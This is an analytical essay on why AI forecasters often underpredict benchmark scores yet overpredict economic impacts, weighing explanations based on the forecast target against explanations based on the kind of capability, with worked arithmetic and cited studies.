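# Test scores, real-world impact and the direction of error in AI forecasts

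## Two directions of error and two explanations

Some forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are about how well AI systems will score on tests of mathematics, programming or general knowledge. Others are about effects outside the tests, such as how many firms will use AI, how much more their workers will produce and which jobs will disappear. Over the past decade, test scores have often risen faster than forecast, while many of the predicted economic effects did not happen by the forecast date.

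In August 2021 professional forecasters, competing for prize money, expected the best AI system of June 2022 to solve 12.7% of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. The best system solved 50.3%, the contest's organiser reported in *AI forecasting one year in*. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Fortune*, 2026). In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places, according to Gans, an economist who attended Hinton's talk.

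The mathematics forecast fell short and the radiology forecast overshot, perhaps because test scores behave differently from jobs. Or perhaps AI learned competition mathematics faster than it learned radiologists' daily work. Both explanations fit the two cases, but they lead to opposite conclusions about the next forecast.

### Measuring the direction of an error

A forecast target is the quantity or event that a forecast is about. A late forecast, or underprediction, puts an event later or a value lower than it turns out to be. An early forecast, or overprediction, puts the event sooner or the value higher. "Late" and "early" describe the forecast, not the technology, so a forecast is late when progress is faster than expected.

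Contest forecasters usually supply a whole probability distribution, which allows a finer measure called the outcome percentile. This is the probability the forecaster assigned to values at or below the one that occurred. A forecaster underpredicted if the percentile is above 50 and overpredicted if it is below 50.

Suppose a forecaster's median for next year's score on some test is 40%, her 90th percentile is 60%, and the actual score is 65%. The score is above her 90th percentile, so the outcome percentile is above 90 and the forecast was late. The exact outcome percentile depends on the shape of her distribution. If it is normal, the 20 points between her median and her 90th percentile equal 1.28 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 15.6 points. The actual score is 25 points, or 1.6 standard deviations, above her median, which puts the outcome percentile at about 95. A less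 confident forecaster with the same median and a 90th percentile of 70% would also have missed by 25 points, but her outcome percentile would be about 86.

One such miss is weak evidence of bias. A well-calibrated forecaster should see a result above her 90th percentile on one question in ten. Over many questions, her outcome percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a cluster near either end is a sign that her forecasts are miscalibrated. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, ran this check on a set of questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The pooled questions showed no bias, although test scores came in above the forecasts and computing power and publication counts came in below them. Errors in opposite directions cancel when pooled, so an analyst has to group the questions by what they measure before checking for bias.

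The analyst also has to make sure that a higher percentile always means faster progress. For some quantities a lower number means faster progress, so Prieto reversed the percentile for those. Dates also need to be reversed, because an earlier date means faster progress. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI systems reached it in July 2025. That date fell at about the 2nd percentile of the superforecasters' expectations, or about the 98th after reversal, so they expected the result much later than it happened.

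Nobody can do such a calculation for Hinton's remark, because he gave no probability distribution. He called the outcome "completely obvious", which suggests near-certainty, but one can only check whether it happened by the dates he gave. Public predictions about jobs often take this form. The direction of their error may be clear, but nobody can measure its size on the same scale as a contest entry's.

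### The chain from a test score to the economy

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Between a higher benchmark score and a change in the economy lie several steps, and a forecaster can choose any of them as the target:

1. **Test score:** how many of the benchmark's tasks the system gets right.
2. **Performance in the field:** how well the system does the work for real users with real material.
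3. **Adoption:** the share of people, firms or working hours that use AI at all, whatever the effect.
4. **Productivity:** how much more, or better, work comes out of the same hours.
5. **Employment or output:** how many people hold the job, or how much the economy produces.

Every target after the test score is an impact target, meaning one outside a test. Progress at one step does not guarantee progress at the next.

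The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI capabilities and risks, concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. In one medical study it cites, models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examines 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering and finds that systems with high scores often failed to help reliably. Part of the problem is that evaluators mistake what people can do with AI assistance for what they have durably learned. The 28 cases are enough to show that a gap between scores and real-world usefulness exists, but not how common it is.

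The evidence on the step to adoption is weaker. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) found that adoption was lower than the share of work scenarios that AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks of several steps) completed correctly. It estimated adoption from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. But conversations with newer models would give a more recent picture of use, as the paper acknowledges, and some of the agents' tools were simulated. Some of the gap may therefore come from comparing older usage with newer systems, or from scenarios that are easier than real office work.

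Firms that do adopt AI may still gain little. *Position: Adopting AI in Practice Does Not Guarantee the Productivity Boost* (2026) lists five conditions that affect the gain, including workers' initial ability, the time they need to learn the tool and how flexible the organisation's goals are. The paper extends an economic model, so the list suggests where gains might be lost but doesn't estimate how much. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, note that standard economic theory does not determine how rapid technical change affects employment in the short run. Automating some of a person's tasks often raises the value of the others.

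Other writers divide the chain differently. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish new AI methods, the products built on them and the adoption of those products, and argue that each moves at its own speed. In Narayanan's slides of the same title, the language model is the method, a code editor with built-in AI is the product, and individuals who make simple apps with it are the early adopters. Later, people and institutions adapt, and software tailored to each user might become common.

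A forecast about a late step therefore contains forecasts about the earlier ones. Karger and his co-authors call economic predictions like this joint forecasts, because they cover both what AI will be able to do and how it will spread. If such a forecast fails, the failure alone does not show which part was wrong. Their survey separates the two parts. It describes slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI capabilities by 2030, then asks each respondent how likely each scenario is and what the economy would look like under it. Few public predictions separate the two this clearly. Hinton's prediction covered both whether AI would read images well and whether radiologists would still be needed. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he later said he had meant only the reading of images.

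### Why the famous cases cannot settle it

According to the target explanation, errors differ in direction because test scores and impacts are different kinds of forecast target. A score can jump on the day a laboratory releases a model, while an impact occurs only after the remaining steps in the chain. According to the capability explanation, errors differ because tests and real jobs require different abilities, and AI acquires some of them faster than people expect and others more slowly.

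The terms "well-specified" and "messy" help to keep the explanations apart. Well-specified work has a clear goal, complete instructions and a quick check of success. A MATH problem is a pure case because everything the solver needs is on the page and a marker can compare the answer with the key. Messy work depends on unstated context, long sequences of steps, other people, or judgments of quality that can't be checked automatically.

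Most of the famous forecasts that put AI progress too late concern well-specified work that a test measures, and newer ones look similar. In late 2025, the median forecast from a panel of experts was that the best 2026 score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14%. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level the median expert had expected for the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the problem set had only 15 items, so 33% meant five solved problems and 14% about two. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster writes that a January prediction about the length of software tasks AI could complete half the time already seemed too conservative by early March.

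The famous early forecasts are mostly about real-world impact in messy work. Radiologists, for example, spend much of their day on tasks other than diagnosis, and Hinton's advice was about how many of them to train. So the familiar comparison changes both the kind of work and what is being forecast.

A little arithmetic makes the difficulty plain. Imagine that forecasts of well-specified test scores have an average outcome percentile of 80, and forecasts of messy impacts an average of 30. The gap is 50 points. If the two influences simply add, then

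gap = effect of the target + effect of the kind of work.

The split could be 50 and 0, 0 and 50, or 25 and 25. More cases of the same two sorts would give a more precise estimate of the total but leave the split unknown. In its review of a 2025 forecasting survey, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, discusses a much-quoted remark that has the same ambiguity. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that models become more impressive at the pace that people with short timelines predict, and more useful at the pace that people with long timelines predict. "Useful" could mean either that a model can do messy work or that somebody has put it to work.

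The overlap is not a coincidence, because the need for a clear score also affects which kinds of work are chosen. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less it tends to resemble the complex, contextual work of a profession. They add that forecasting has a similar problem, because questions need unambiguous outcomes, which question writers get by asking about narrow skills such as exam performance.

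The pattern also has exceptions. In the contest that included MATH, forecasters overestimated the score on adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests how well image classifiers withstand deliberately altered pictures. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the revenue of three leading AI companies, a measure of real-world impact, was almost double the median forecast. Any explanation of the tendency has to allow for such cases.

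### The four combinations

Separating the effect of the target from that of the work requires forecasts that differ in only one of the two. The table shows what each explanation implies if it alone accounts for the direction of error.

| | Test score | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-specified work** | Both explanations: late | Target explanation: early<br>Capability explanation: late |
| **Messy work** | Target explanation: late<br>Capability explanation: early | Both explanations: early |

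The legal profession, which Narayanan and Kapoor use as an example, can illustrate all four. Sorting legal requests by area of law is well-specified, because each request has a correct label. Preparing a legal filing is messy, because reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy and no single filing is correct. For sorting, a forecaster could predict AI's accuracy on a fixed set of requests, or the share of law firms that let AI do the work. For filings, she could predict the marks that experienced lawyers will give AI-written ones in a blind comparison, or the number of junior lawyers that firms will employ to write filings.

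The two explanations lead to different predictions about law firms' adoption of sorting software and the marks for the filings. If the target decides the error, firms should adopt the software more slowly than she predicted, even though the sorting is simple, and the marks should rise faster than she predicted, even though the drafting is messy. If the kind of capability decides it, firms should adopt the software sooner than she predicted, and the marks should rise more slowly. If both matter, the errors in these two mixed cases should be smaller than in the other two, and the stronger influence would determine their direction.

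Good evidence for the mixed cells is hard to find. A test of messy work needs a scoring rule, and writing one tends to remove some of the mess. Epoch AI notes, for example, that the tasks in RE-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended machine-learning problems, are "clean", with good feedback and little going on in parallel, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. The impact of AI on well-specified work is hard to isolate because people seldom hold jobs that consist only of well-specified tasks, so employment figures nearly always include messy work too. Adoption of AI for a single task is easier to separate from messy work, but public forecasts more often concern whole occupations.

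### Two rivals that need neither distinction

The forecaster explanation is that the pattern might arise because different people, with different incentives, forecast scores and impacts, rather than because of the targets or abilities. The MATH forecasters were professionals who could earn money for accuracy. Hinton was a scientist speaking on stage, and Gans observes that the diagnostic ability of AI lay within Hinton's expertise but many of the factors behind the demand for radiologists did not. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that computer scientists dominate AI forecasting, and recommends bringing in economists and researchers who study organisations. If this explanation is right, the difference in errors between scores and impacts should shrink or vanish when the same people forecast both under the same incentives.

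The other possible explanation is the way the questions were constructed. Contest questions about benchmarks usually ask for the best score that any system has reached by a certain date, and that record cannot fall. The record on MATH was 6.9% when the forecasters began, so the result could be up to 93 points higher but no lower. The contest's website also limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities, and outcomes are more likely to land at the extreme percentiles of a narrow distribution. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought that a wider limit might have prevented his miss on another benchmark in the contest, but gave a 90% chance that the MATH result would still have landed above his 95th percentile. Asking about scores and impacts in the same format, with comparable room for error in both directions, would test this explanation.

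## The case that the forecast target decides the error

A laboratory can raise a test score by releasing a model. A hospital that wants to use the model to read its scans also needs a product built on it, a connection to patient records, staff training, a regulator's approval and an insurer willing to cover the cases the software misses. It may also have to reorganise the department before anyone saves time. According to the target explanation, forecasters imagine a model that can read the scans but leave out these other steps, so they can be right about what the model can do and still predict its effect years too early.

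### The arithmetic of several steps

Suppose the hospital has to complete five steps by the end of 2030 and has a 70% chance of completing each. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.7^5 ≈ 0.17.

A forecaster who considers only whether the product will exist says 70% when she should say 17%. The mistake is easy to make because no single step looks unlikely.

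Real steps are seldom independent. A rich hospital with a determined director will probably manage all five, while a poor one may fail at several. If half of all hospitals are rich and have a 90% chance at each step, and the other half are poor and have a 50% chance, the average for each step is still 70%. But the chance of completing all five is 59% for a rich hospital and 3% for a poor one, or 31% overall. If the steps always succeeded or failed together, it would be 70%. Correlation can also lower the overall chance below the 17% expected from independent steps, as when staff training and software integration draw on the same budget and finishing one makes the other less likely.

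This kind of multiplication is easy to abuse, because anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting the path to it into enough steps. The forecaster has to estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones succeeded, and also look for ways to skip steps. A doctor who types a question into a chatbot on her own phone has skipped the purchase, the integration and the training, but a survey asking whether doctors use AI would still count her.

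### When AI speeds up part of a job

Even a hospital that completes every step may gain less than the technology seems to promise. Let p be the share of a job's time that AI can speed up, and s the factor by which it speeds that share up. If the whole job took one unit of time before, it now takes

(1 − p) + p/s.

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. For example, an insurance claims handler might work 40 hours a week and spend 16 of them reading files and drafting letters, so p is 0.4. An AI tool that does this part four times as fast cuts the total to 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 of the original, or 28 hours. A later tool that does it a hundred times as fast cuts the total to 24.2 hours. The second tool is 25 times as fast as the first but saves less than four more hours, because the handler still has 24 hours of phone calls, site visits and negotiation. A forecaster who saw only the 25-fold improvement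 would greatly overestimate the time saved. The same limit applies to what a hospital gains from faster image reading.

The handler's letters may not be what delays a claim. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a reply to their critics, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write that AI usually speeds up parts of a workflow that earlier technology had already made efficient, while regulation and other outside constraints keep the real bottlenecks in place. They add that in law and scientific research, rivals may spend the time they save on outdoing each other. Rozenshtein, Curl and colleagues (2026) discuss a report that applies this reasoning to lawyers and concludes that, because of how the profession is structured, legal services won't become dramatically cheaper anytime soon.

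The formula leaves out the time people spend checking AI's work. If the claims handler spends four hours a week correcting the letters, her 28 hours become 32. The formula also treats p as fixed, although p matters more than s once the tool is fast. Doubling p to 0.8 at the original fourfold speed would cut her week to 16 hours. The effect is larger close to full automation, where raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 lifts the maximum speed-up from tenfold to a hundredfold. Someone who extrapolated from years of modest gains would then underestimate the gains to come.

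The formula alone is not evidence for the target explanation, since p can be low for different reasons. The law might require a human signature, which is an obstacle outside the AI system and fits the target explanation. But p could also be low because AI cannot yet negotiate with an angry claimant, and that missing ability fits the capability explanation.

### Electric motors, computers and the J-curve

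Economists were studying such delays long before chatbots existed. In the late 1980s the Nobel laureate Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David looked for a precedent for this puzzle, known as Solow's paradox, in electric power. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) describes economists' surprise that a wave of major inventions came with disappointing productivity growth. In an earlier version, David (1989) suggested that people in 1900 could have said much the same about the dynamo, a machine that generates electric current.

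Electricity spread slowly. Edison patented his light bulb in 1880, but by the turn of the century only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, and its owner had to place the machines that needed the most power close to it. The first factories to switch to electricity replaced that engine with an electric one and kept the building as it was, and their productivity barely improved, according to History News Network. The gains came when owners rebuilt on a single floor, arranged the machines in the order of production and gave each worker a small motor to start and stop at will. Those workers needed more training and different contracts. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*,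 date the marked acceleration in American manufacturing productivity to the years after the First World War, nearly four decades after Edison opened his first central power station.

Those four decades shouldn't be used as a forecast for AI. David himself warned that the comparison between computers and dynamos has many limits if taken literally. An office worker can start using AI in a browser tab, without the new building that a mill owner needed. But the history does show that productivity gains can come years after adoption, so a forecaster who correctly predicted how many factories would install motors could still have predicted the rise in output far too early.

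Computers eventually did raise productivity. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research, including a 2004 study by Fernald and Ramnath that documented faster productivity growth in the 1990s and suggested that the benefits came where firms reorganised production. A forecaster who relied on Solow's remark would have underestimated productivity growth over the next decade.

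Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson attribute part of the delay to measurement. Before firms can benefit from a new general-purpose technology, they have to invest in things that rarely appear in their accounts, such as redesigned procedures, reorganised data and retrained staff. Statisticians count the hours spent on this work as costs but leave the resulting asset out of their measure of output.

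A hypothetical firm of 100 employees makes 100 units a year. In the first year of adopting AI, ten of them stop production work to redesign the firm around it, so the firm makes 90 units and its measured productivity falls by 10%. If the accountants had counted the new procedures as output worth ten units, measured productivity would not have changed. Later all 100 employees return to production and make 115 units a year. Measured productivity is then 28% above its low point, partly because the firm is using procedures that its accountants never recorded as an asset. The three economists call this dip and later rise the productivity J-curve. Forecasters can predict the gain too early by expecting it in the first year, or too late by concluding from the dip that the technology has failed.

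Executives' accounts of AI are consistent with the start of such a curve. Baslandze and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 finance chiefs between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, they credited AI with raising labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025. The changes in revenue and headcount they attributed to AI implied smaller gains, from about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services to about 0.8% in high-skill services such as finance. The researchers think the difference probably reflects revenue that has yet to arrive and quality improvements that revenue does not capture. It could also mean that executives overrate a tool they have paid for.

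The survey also asked why firms had not invested, and 36% cited an untrained workforce, which is the kind of obstacle the target explanation emphasises. But 42% said the technology was still too immature, which is a complaint about what AI can do.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this history to AI in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to affect the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They put electricity in the same category, so the word doesn't mean minor. They distinguish methods, applications and adoption, which each move at their own speed, from diffusion, the wider process in which firms, habits and laws change around an application.

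Methods can improve quickly because a program can practise in simulation. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving and so produced better data. But this took more than two decades because engineers could not safely put thousands of cars that drove badly on the road. Applications can also fail after a good test result. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the model had partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made.

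Whether an adoption forecast is too high or too low can depend on what it counts. The essay cites a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A forecast of 20% on both measures would have been too low for people and too high for hours. Narayanan and Kapoor later summarized this as "deployment is not diffusion". OpenAI could offer its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, to all its paying customers at once. Nearly a year later, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day.

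Critics have often read the thesis as a bet that AI progress will stall. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this reading in the guide, saying they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep improving fast, so how good a new model is should not change anyone's mind about their view. They concede that the thesis, stated this way, can look "almost tautological", and that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves. Almost any pace of progress on benchmarks is compatible with the thesis, so it is hard to test with a forecasting record.

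*AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's impact may come gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. If this is right, a forecaster who uses the electric motor as a precedent could be accurate for some years and then expect further effects much later than they arrive.

Some impacts may never have to wait for organisations to change. In a May 2026 sequel to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs but not about danger. They point out that their argument about misuse, unlike their argument about the labour market, does not rest on slow diffusion, since an attacker can do harm without reorganising a company. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Narayanan, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra says that replacing every last job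 has to wait for the most cautious adopters in medicine and law, but that the first explosive consequences could come from whoever moves fastest.

Her distinction makes the target explanation more precise. One successful system is enough for a benchmark record and one successful attacker is enough for a first cyberattack, but a change in national employment requires thousands of employers to act. If missing steps cause the error, forecasts of a first occurrence should be early by a smaller margin than forecasts of an average, even when both concern effects outside a test.

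### Slow effects do not make a forecast early

The history and the arithmetic are about how long things take. A forecast is early only if the forecaster expected them to take less time than they did. The error in the date of an impact is the sum of two others:

error in the impact date = error in the capability date + (assumed delay − actual delay),

where a positive number means a late forecast. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to master some task in 2030 and to change the profession two years later, in 2032. AI masters the task in 2027, and the profession changes ten years after that, in 2037. She was three years late about the capability and underestimated the delay by eight years, so she was five years early about the impact. One person can therefore make both of the characteristic mistakes. But if she had assumed a delay of 12 years, she would have forecast 2042 and been five years late,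 although diffusion took a full decade.

So the target explanation needs evidence that forecasters ignore or underestimate the delay. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say they do, and that the AI community "consistently overestimates" real-world impact because it focuses on benchmarks. They support this with examples, such as the excitement over GPT-4's bar exam results, rather than with a sample of dated forecasts. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Mounk recalls a now-famous Silicon Valley figure who in 2017 pointed at a green field and said robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months. His forecast was certainly too early, but robots that could build skyscrapers did not exist, so his error can't be attributed to neglecting the delay alone.

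Daniel Kokotajlo makes a better case study because he forecast both kinds of target. In 2021 Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published a description of the world up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but say that those about its social impact mostly got the direction wrong, which he conceded. Because the same person made both kinds of forecast, differences between forecasters can't easily explain the contrast. Still, he is only one forecaster, and getting the direction of a social change wrong is different from expecting it too soon.

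Others do consider the delay. Outlook India's *AI’s Real Test Is Diffusion, Not Disruption* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, distinguished what AI can do from how long its abilities take to spread. Speaking at a summit in India in February 2026, he blamed slow adoption by companies for much of the shortfall in economic impact, according to the article. Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless cite his warnings about white-collar jobs as an example of a claim that is unlikely to come true, so a forecaster may know about the delay and, in their view, still allow too little for it. *The pause before the gale* describes a New York Times panel of experts who expected AI to spread through the economy over about five years without mass unemployment. In *When will average people feel AI’s impact?*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) writes that society resists change more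 now than it did in earlier industrial revolutions. If people like these make the forecasts, neglect of the delay may cause little error.

Metaculus's record supports the target explanation less than it first appears to. Prieto notes that the results are consistent with AI advancing quickly on benchmarks while its effects lag, but he doubts that reading. Some of the computing questions concerned supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations, and counts of new papers may depend on when conferences are held. Outcomes on the economic questions, such as those about the market value of technology companies, were only slightly below the forecasts, and chance could easily account for the difference. Share prices can also rise on the day investors hear of a new model, long before any customer has reorganised to use it, so even a clear result on those questions would have been weak evidence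 about whether forecasters neglect the steps between a new model and its real-world effects.

### Evidence that would count against it

The clearest evidence against the claim of neglect would be adoption or revenue that repeatedly exceeded forecasts. In one case already mentioned, AI companies' revenue was almost double the median forecast. A defender could reply that subscription payments come early in the chain, since a firm can buy AI before it has learned to use it, and that the real test is how much the customer gains. This reply is fair if the defender makes it before the results are known. If defenders can decide afterwards that any impact that arrived quickly had few steps, no result could count against the explanation.

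Forecasts of AI's social effects have gone wrong in more than one way. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that AI companions and the harm some chatbots do by flattering their users surprised most people, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised by September 2025. If forecasters' only mistake had been to forget the steps between a capability and its effects, they should have expected AI companions too soon as well. It seems more likely that they had not thought of companions.

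An experiment could test directly whether forecasters neglect the steps a firm must take before it can use an AI system. Researchers would describe the same future system to two groups of forecasters and ask both when half of all law firms will use it for a given task. One group would also receive a list of the steps, with no information about how long each takes. If that group gave later dates, and those dates proved more accurate, the forecasters without the list had been overlooking the steps. If both groups gave the same dates and those dates proved too early, the error would have another cause, perhaps what the forecasters believed the system could do.

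## The case that the kind of capability decides the error

According to the capability explanation, when forecasters expect an effect too soon, the usual reason is that the AI system cannot do the job. They can make this error even after allowing plenty of time for purchasing, staff training and regulation. Tests consist mostly of well-specified work, at which AI improves quickly because developers can check whether an answer is right and train the system on the result. Jobs also require messy work, where this kind of training helps much less. If this explanation is right, firms that were slow to adopt AI may have judged it correctly, and the forecasters expected too much of the system rather than of its users.

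AI has changed some professions much more than others, which lends some support to the view that the kind of capability decides the error. Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* describes how, within about eighteen months, many programmers went from writing code to describing the code they want and having AI agents write it. Lawyers, architects and salespeople use AI too, but it has not transformed their work in the same way. Software companies also have budgets, managers and cautious customers, so slow institutions alone would not explain the difference. But programmers need no licence and are used to trying new tools, which would speed up adoption whatever the system could do. And the mass unemployment many people expected in software has not occurred, so AI's ability to write code was not enough to make that forecast come true.

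### Training on a reward that a program can check

Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at competition mathematics. The developer collects problems with known answers, has the model attempt each one many times, and runs a program that compares the answers with the key. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. In one common version of this method, called reinforcement learning, the program then compares each attempt with the average for the same problem:

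advantage = score − average score.

If two attempts out of ten are right, the average score is 0.2, so each right attempt has an advantage of +0.8 and each wrong one −0.2. The training program then makes the steps in the right attempts more likely and the steps in the wrong ones less likely. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. Checking an answer takes almost no work, so a developer with more computing power can give the model more practice.

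The method needs some successes, because if all ten attempts at a problem fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. Once a model occasionally solves a type of problem, further training can make it succeed most of the time. A forecaster who extrapolates from the years of near-zero scores will then expect the rise too late.

Developers can apply the method wherever a program can check the results. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify them, and programmers can run code to see whether it works. Practice in these fields carries over to real use, as Understanding AI points out, because a programming language follows the same rules in training as anywhere else. Roboticists call the difference between practice and reality the sim-to-real gap. The company Figure trained a robot to walk in a simulation that provided years of practice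 in a few hours, and the real robot then walked without further changes. Hammering a nail is harder to learn this way because a hammer shifts in the hand, while the floor stays still underfoot. If the simulated forces are slightly off, the robot may learn a technique that fails with a real hammer.

### Where success is hard to score

A developer who wanted to train a model to negotiate insurance settlements would have no accurate simulation of an angry claimant. The model could practise on another model that plays the claimant, but it might learn what works on that model rather than on people. Real negotiations are slow, and the developer can't rerun one with a different opening sentence. The outcome is also hard to score, because a low settlement looks like a success until the claimant sues, and by then it is hard to tell which sentence led to the lawsuit.

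The developer could pay experts to judge the model's work instead. Suppose experts approve letters drafted by one method 60% of the time and letters drafted by a slightly worse method 50% of the time. The developer would need about 200 judgments for each method to separate the two by two standard errors. At 15 minutes a judgment, that is 100 hours of expert time for a comparison the developer could make at once with an answer key. More judgments reduce random disagreement but not a bias the experts share, so if they tend to approve letters that sound confident, the model will learn to write that way.

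In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho applies this reasoning to his own trade, writing. Good writing is hard to measure, so AI companies can't easily tell whether a change to a model has improved it. He thinks this is part of the reason that models which reason at length have gained more in mathematics than in prose. His second reason is that the market for writing is smaller. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median pay of $133,000, and around 350,000 writing jobs with a median of roughly $70,000. Multiplying jobs by median pay makes the market for software work about nine times as large. Slow progress in writing may therefore partly reflect what AI companies have chosen to work on, and it could speed up if they chose differently.

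The division between easy and hard work for computers has also moved before, as Erdil (2025) recounts in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, another essay for Epoch AI. In 2013 the economists Frey and Osborne argued that computers would do relatively well at clearly specified problems with measurable criteria for success, because a programmer had to write a rule for every contingency. Over the next decade neural networks learned from data to do many tasks that nobody had written rules for. Language models learned to produce readable prose by predicting text, without a score for good prose. Erdil accepts that clear specifications may still matter, but now because they make reinforcement learning easier. Developers can train systems on messy work by hiring people to demonstrate it, or by releasing an imperfect system and letting it learn from its mistakes, although Understanding AI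 considers both much slower and more expensive than simulation. If developers find a better method, forecasters who assume that messy work will stay hard will predict progress on it too late.

### Why a high score can go with little use

The need for quick scoring affects tests as well as training. Researchers want to run a test often and automatically to compare each new model with the last, and Epoch AI argues that this restricts them to "clean" tasks with definite endings. In 2016 researchers who worked on language models seldom considered whether the models could do paid work, so they may also have deliberately chosen simple tasks as convenient substitutes for real ones. They had reason to choose tasks just within reach, too, because a test on which every system scores zero can't rank them. Models then improved faster than the researchers had expected and got high scores on tests that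 nobody had designed to measure economic usefulness.

Newer tests use tasks from paid occupations but keep some of the old restrictions. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three of them. In each, the system receives one set of instructions and submits one set of results, with no client to question and no company strategy to consider. One uses real freelance projects, but only those whose results a rater can judge by looking or listening. Brand and Burnham conclude that very high scores would not mean that AI could do all the work of a profession, and that people would instead delegate more tasks and spend more of their day planning and checking.

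A high score can also hide how often a system fails. METR, a research organisation, measures AI by its time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs) that a system completes half the time. In the spring of 2025 the best system had a horizon of about an hour on tasks that mostly involved software. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, asked why most emails, which take far less than an hour, still needed a human writer. Part of his answer is that 50% is a low standard. Under his rough reading of METR's curve,

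odds of success ≈ time horizon ÷ length of task.

A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which limits the task to 15 minutes, and a rate of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, which limits it to 36 seconds. By the same formula, even a system with a 16-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about ten minutes. METR's researchers warn that they have too little data to estimate such high success rates. The people METR paid to attempt the hour-long tasks completed only about half of them, but some gave up early because the payment scheme rewarded moving on.

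Another part of the answer is that real tasks can depend on context that test questions rarely require. To reply to an email about a project, Ho may need to remember a conversation in a corridor and know how blunt he likes to be with that colleague. METR has tried to measure such differences by counting how many of 16 "messiness" factors a task has, such as surroundings that change during the work or a result that no program can fully score.

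Developers can widen the gap further by training for the test. In *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, Chowdhury and Kumar describe Devin, a coding agent that scored impressively on SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, but got stuck in error-prone loops when users gave it complicated problems.

### Reasoning from what AI cannot yet do

A missing ability makes an impact forecast too early only if the forecaster believed that AI had that ability or would soon have it. A test score can easily create that belief. A person who passes a bar exam can usually hold a conversation with a client, notice when the client is hiding something and remember last week's meeting. Almost every candidate has these abilities, so examiners don't test them. An AI system can pass the exam without them, so a forecaster who reads its score as she would a person's will expect it to practise law earlier than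 it does.

In his essay on his own job, Ho describes a related mistake, in which forecasters reduce a job to one task, predict when AI will do that task, and treat that date as the end of the job. For example, Epoch AI's staff prepare questions before podcast interviews. If AI became better at that, they would still have to understand the answers and ask good follow-up questions on the spot. Often nobody notices these remaining tasks until AI has taken over the earlier ones.

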